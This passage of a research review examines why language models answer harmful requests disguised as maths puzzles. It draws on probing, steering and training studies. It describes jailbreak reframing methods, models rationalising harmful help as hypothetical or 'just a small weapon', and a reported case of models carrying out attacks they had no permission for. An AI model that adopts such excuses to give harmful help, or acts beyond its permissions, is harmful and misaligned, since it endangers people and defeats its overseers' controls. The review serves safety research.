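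The broken-link explanation is that the model does represent the harm, but this doesn't trigger a refusal. Detecting harm and declining a request could be separate steps in the model's computation, and training may have connected them only loosely. If so, the sentence about injuries will have little effect, because the model already represents that information.

The unfamiliar-format explanation is that a model could learn from its training to refuse requests worded in certain ways. Most harmful requests that developers collect for safety training are ordinary prose, while the maths problems in a model's training nearly always have an answer the model should give. The effect of restoring the victim would then depend on the wording. "A worker loses a finger" should bring refusals back, but an extra variable for the number of lost fingers should not.

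The competing-goal explanation is that the model detects the harm and has some tendency to decline, but has a stronger tendency to finish a well-posed problem. If so, putting the victim back into the problem should bring back some of the refusals, with a larger increase for a death than for a bruise. The response should also depend on the task, so a model that solves for *n* might still object if asked whether the plant should make the cut.

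The broken-link and unfamiliar-format explanations could both be true of the same model, because the first concerns where in the model the failure occurs and the second concerns how training produced it. Only the hidden-harm explanation requires the model to be unaware of the harm, in the limited sense that nothing in its internal states distinguishes the request from a harmless one. Researchers can look for such a difference directly.

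### Zhao and colleagues' probing experiments

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at two positions in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). The first position was the last token of the user's request. The second was the end of the formatting that a chat system adds between the request and the model's reply.

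For each place and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused (*μ*ₕ) and of harmless requests that it accepted (*μ*ₛ). They then scored any other request with hidden state *h* by

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *μ*ₕ) − cos(*h*, *μ*ₛ),

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A positive score means that the request sits closer to the refused harmful ones.

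Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it accepts can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the two always occur together. The requests that the models got wrong are more informative. Llama 3, for instance, refused a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the models had accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that they had refused mostly scored as harmless. At the later position, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. So the models' states tracked harm first and refusal slightly later.

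### Steering

A hidden state can correlate with harm without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Zhao and colleagues subtracted one average from the other to get a "harmfulness direction" at the earlier position and a "refusal direction" at the later one. Steering means adding one of these directions to the model's hidden states while it processes a request. With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction should make the request look more harmful, and adding the refusal direction should make it look more like something to refuse.

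Both directions made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, the harmfulness direction 94% of the time at the best layer and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

In a further experiment, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, which reversed the usual pattern of "Certainly" beginning a helpful answer and "No" a refusal. If steering made the model treat a harmless request as harmful, its answer should therefore change from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction had this effect, while steering along the refusal direction left the answers at "No".

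This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries something like a judgment, because the same push produced refusals in one task and "Certainly" in the other. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change that judgment. If the refusal direction only makes refusing words more likely, the model will output "No" regardless of any judgment about harm, and "No" was already the right answer for the harmless requests.

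### How often does the harm stay visible?

Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness score into a detector and tested it on requests the models had handled wrongly. The table shows how often the detector classified them correctly.

| Request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded, accepted | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmful, reworded to be persuasive, accepted | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
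| Harmless, refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

In Llama 2, nearly all the plainly worded harmful requests that the model did not refuse still registered as harmful, as expected if the link is broken. In the other two models, 41% and 45% of them registered as harmless. For persuasively reworded requests, the share that registered as harmless ranged from 25% in Qwen2 to 58% in Llama 2. When text was added around a harmful request without redescribing the request itself, it registered as harmful at least 91% of the time in five of six comparisons. The exception was one kind of added text in Qwen2, where the figure was 53.5%.

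The paper's results overall favour the broken-link explanation. But a puzzle framing redescribes the request, so it is more like persuasive rewording than added text, and the rewording results leave the most room for the hidden-harm explanation. None of the experiments used requests recast as abstract problems. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say the findings may not carry over to larger models.

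### Does the detector detect harm?

*False Sense of Security* (2025) disputes the assumption behind this kind of probing. Its tests suggest that classifiers trained on hidden states mostly learn patterns of instruction and alarming words. The classifiers failed in similar ways in the first, middle and last layers, and they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

Zhao and colleagues also drew their refused harmless requests from XSTest, and their detector classified most of them correctly. This is likely in part because they included other XSTest prompts when computing the average for harmless requests, so that average already reflected harmless sentences with words like "kill". A detector built only from ordinary requests might have done worse. If the harmfulness score depends to some extent on wording, a persuasive request could score high because alarming words remain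 in it, and a puzzle could score low because it lacks them.

Later studies agree that models detect harm and produce refusals partly separately, but they disagree about how separate the two are. *HARC* (2026) found the harm and refusal directions closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and furthest apart in the late ones, with a similar structure in five model families. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a multilingual model's harm directions were nearly the same in English and several Indian languages (a cosine similarity of 0.90), but the later change that accompanied refusal was almost unrelated to them (at most 0.10). *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) studied harmful requests that reach a model through its tools. It found the harm and refusal directions strongly aligned wherever it could estimate both, at 0.76 to 0.97 of the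 highest value the measurement allowed. Differences in position, layer and method could account for much of this disagreement.

The studies of languages and tools make it less likely that hidden harm explains the effect of unfamiliar formats in general, since the harm remained readable in both. But it could still explain the effect of puzzles, because a puzzle may not describe the act or the victim, whereas a translated request describes both.

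Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asks which of a model's representations affect its refusals. In OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate training stages, the directions that separate moral from neutral text had formed by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction came almost entirely from later training, and its cosine similarity to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was only 0.155.

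Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the model's internal state between matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content changed moral judgments more, but swapping moral content beyond a single harm direction had no further effect on refusals. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content, and wording and format are obvious candidates for that part. If this is right, a sentence about Joan Pickett could change a model's moral judgment of the inspection plan a good deal but its refusal very little, unless it also strengthened the signal along that harm direction.

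The test used 42 pairs of requests and one model. Llama's refusals seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

### Moral content or the word "morally"?

If refusals depend on a model's moral judgment, it matters what triggers that judgment. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether the internal components that change a model's moral answers respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct against a norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

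One study used pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differ in prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 were kept based on their ratings. The models then completed sentences containing each phrase, with and without "morally" after it.

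To find out which components mattered, Liga and colleagues copied the output of one attention head (a part of the model that brings in information from earlier words) from the better version of a pair into the worse one, and measured how much the answer changed. They had already chosen ten influential heads in each model using other moral pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for more of the effect on moral pairs than on non-moral pairs. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The models therefore seem to use mostly the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark.

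The word "morally" itself mattered more for another kind of component, the "features" into which researchers often break down hidden states. These are patterns that they hope correspond to single concepts. The features that had seemed moral responded almost as strongly to a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as to a real moral case, and they barely responded to moral cases without the word. Anyone who used these features to measure whether a puzzle framing hides the moral side of a request could wrongly conclude that the model had missed it, when the prompt only lacked the word.

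The heads are more informative about puzzles, because the models relied on them even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgment. On 400 everyday scenarios from another benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So a model can evaluate conduct without any moral vocabulary. That counts against the simplest form of the hidden-harm explanation, in which dropping alarming and moral words is enough to hide the harm.

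Two smaller findings suggest that having a person in the text makes some difference to how a model evaluates it. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for about 1.22 times as much of the effect when something good or bad happened to a person as when the phrase described only a thing, even if nobody's conduct was in question. Liga and colleagues also wrote 23 sets of two pairs, and the two pairs in each set differed only in who would suffer, for example by setting off without fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. The models judged the harm to others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. Both analyses were exploratory, and language models rather than the annotators checked the phrases.

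The study measured which word the models would write next after a short English phrase, and did not measure refusals. The instruction-trained models received plain text without their usual chat format, so we don't know whether the same heads matter when they answer a user. When the models had to choose between two options instead of completing a sentence, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models. Every phrase stated the act openly. Schein and Gray's theory that people supply a missing victim applies to acts that already look wrong, and the same may be true of these heads, but an expression like *b*/*n* doesn't state an act.

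### Safety training and new formats

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on requests recast as mathematics. The study tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI reasoning model also in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The model gave seriously harmful answers to none of the plain requests in StrongREJECT and to 8% of the versions rewritten as maths problems.

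An increase from 0% to 8% fits the unfamiliar-format explanation, but it also fits the others, since a rewritten request differs from the original in several ways. These are rates of harmful answers, not refusals, so the refusal rate may have fallen by more. At least in this model, the framing usually failed to produce a seriously harmful answer.

The researchers next taught the model a constitution, a written set of rules that included avoiding harm. They used documents about the rules, sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The maths problems in the training were ordinary, but afterwards the model gave harmful answers to fewer of the rewritten requests. The training therefore affected a format it did not specifically cover, which is evidence against the strongest version of the unfamiliar-format explanation, in which safety training never spreads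 to new formats. It also means that the model could recognise the harm in at least some of the puzzles.

A further stage of training did the opposite, rewarding the model for answering harmful requests in mathematical form and penalising it for answering the plain versions. Within 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of the mathematical versions to answering 82%, while still refusing nearly all the plain ones. The models with a constitution learned more slowly, reaching 60% at the same point, but ended up about as bad. This shows that a model can learn to refuse based on the form of a request, regardless of its content. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training has this effect, because this training rewarded the model for treating the two forms differently.

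In 92% of the harmful answers from the models with a constitution, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same training, and that model often treated a seriously harmful request as a standard optimization problem. Those cases look like hidden harm or a competing goal, since the model does the calculation without any argument about rules. The models with a constitution had plainly recognized that a rule might be relevant, but reminding them of the constitution did not bring their refusals back to anything near the earlier level.

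### When the model supplies the framing

The abstract description can come from a reasoning model as well as from the user, if the model decides partway through its reasoning that a harmful request is hypothetical or academic. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,018 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before answering) from four open models. Each of the 56,931 sentences was labelled with one of 16 roles. One role, "constraint reframing", covers sentences that recast a request as hypothetical, educational, fictional, academic or theoretical, so that a safety rule seems not to apply.

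Constraint reframing appeared in 660 sentences, which is 1.16% of the total and an average of 0.65 per trace, so at least 35% of the traces had none. The share of sentences is low partly because the traces are long. A model needs only one sentence to excuse itself and may then write dozens of harmful ones. Constraint reframing made up 23% of the 2,820 sentences that set safety aside or justified helping, compared with 28% for sentences that assumed the user had a good motive.

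In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither an excuse nor any expression of caution. So when these models complied, they usually didn't need to justify it, at least not immediately beforehand.

Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces that an earlier project had labelled harmful or partly harmful. We therefore can't use the 1.16% to estimate how often reframing leads to compliance, since we don't know how often reframing appears in traces that end in refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the labelling, guided by 691 sentences that people had labelled. The overall mix of its labels closely matched the mix of people's labels, but this doesn't establish that the model labelled individual sentences correctly.

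Whether the user or the model supplies the framing matters for the four explanations. A user's puzzle may never state its harmful purpose, so the model would have to infer it. When the model supplies the framing, it has usually started from a request that states the purpose, so hidden harm can't be the full explanation. But some of the prompts in *HarmThoughts* were deliberate attempts to get around safety training, and a sentence that describes a request as fictional may only be repeating the prompt's claim.

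Models can also invent the excuse without help. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), reasoning models given further training on harmless maths or code problems began to assume that harmful requests were hypothetical, or that the user meant well. They could still recognise the harm when asked to classify the requests. This is some of the best evidence for a competing goal, since the extra training rewarded solving problems and contained nothing harmful. But the paper attributes the behaviour both to greater compliance and to a lower internal estimate of how harmful a request is, so the model's assumptions may also have made some of the harm less apparent in later reasoning steps. A small amount of training in safety reasoning largely fixed the problem.

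The same habit appears in models that act instead of just answering. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined cases in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other models carried out attacks they had no permission for. Depending on the model, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in their reasoning in 11% to 57% of those cases, often while also claiming that the targets were simulated. Calling a target simulated makes the harm hypothetical, which is one of the four kinds of psychological distance, and these models did so without a user's puzzle to prompt them.

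### Models that reason about a safety policy

Some developers train models to reason through a written safety policy before they answer. This should help when a user poses a puzzle, because checking whether a rule applies gives the model a reason to work out what the puzzle is for. But the model may also conclude that no rule applies, and the user's framing gives it an argument for that conclusion.

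Khursheed and colleagues' results show that the second possibility does occur. Teaching a model rules made it slower to learn harmful behaviour, but once it had learned it, its reasoning was much more likely to include an argument that the rules didn't cover the case. The reason the constitution gave for its rules made little difference. Reblitz-Richardson reports that gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning could include arguments for or against refusing.

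Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded the models for breaking the rules, so these results don't show that policy reasoning makes models less safe overall. We also can't apply the 1.16% figure to models that reason about policy, because the four models in *HarmThoughts* had relatively weak safety training and mentioned a law, rule or guideline in fewer than 1% of their sentences. A model that discusses rules in every answer has many more chances to reinterpret one. The findings do suggest that a model trained to recall the policy also needs practice at deciding whether a disguised request falls under it.

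### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations remain plausible, but for different requests. Hidden harm must be the explanation when the text gives no clue to the purpose, as with the bare cost function, and Zhao and colleagues' figures for persuasive rewording suggest that it also explains some less extreme cases. It can't explain a model that writes down the danger and then calls the request theoretical. The broken link has the most support from evidence inside models, but mainly for requests that still state the harm. An unfamiliar format is the most natural account of how such a break could arise, since OLMo-3 learned moral distinctions in pretraining and learned to refuse in later training. Researchers have tested the competing goal least directly. Its best support comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* and from Meguimtsop and Acuna's finding that models objected far more often when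 asked whether misconduct was acceptable than when asked to help with it.

When Wu and colleagues instructed models to consider consequences, the models refused more of the reworded requests. The instruction added no facts, which suggests that the models had not been using everything they could infer about the harm. This result is consistent with a broken link or a competing goal. It is also consistent with hidden harm, if that includes harm the model could have inferred but didn't.

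Simply asking a model whether a puzzle is dangerous won't settle the matter, since the question may set it looking for a danger it had missed. Three other measurements would be more useful:

| Measurement | Hidden harm | Broken link | Unfamiliar format | Competing goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm signal inside the model on the bare puzzle | weak | strong | weak or strong | strong |
| Response to a harmless puzzle containing an alarming sentence | answers | answers | often refuses | answers |
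| Written reasoning before it solves a harmful puzzle | no mention of harm | may mention harm without acting on it | nothing distinctive | mentions harm, then returns to the problem |

The second row is needed because putting the victim back also puts back alarming words. If a harmless puzzle with an equally alarming sentence draws just as many refusals, the model is responding to vocabulary. The third row is the least reliable because written reasoning can be incomplete.

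An experiment could combine these with the sentence about injuries at the plant. Researchers would record the harm signal and the refusal rate for the cost function alone, for the function with the injuries explained in plain words, and for the function with the same facts in symbols. If the signal and refusals both rose in the two versions that included the injuries, the harm had been hidden. If the signal was strong from the start and refusals never changed, the link between detecting harm and refusing was broken. If refusals rose only for the plain words, the symbolic format was the problem. If refusals rose partway in both versions with the injuries, and the signal was strong throughout, a competing goal would be the best explanation.
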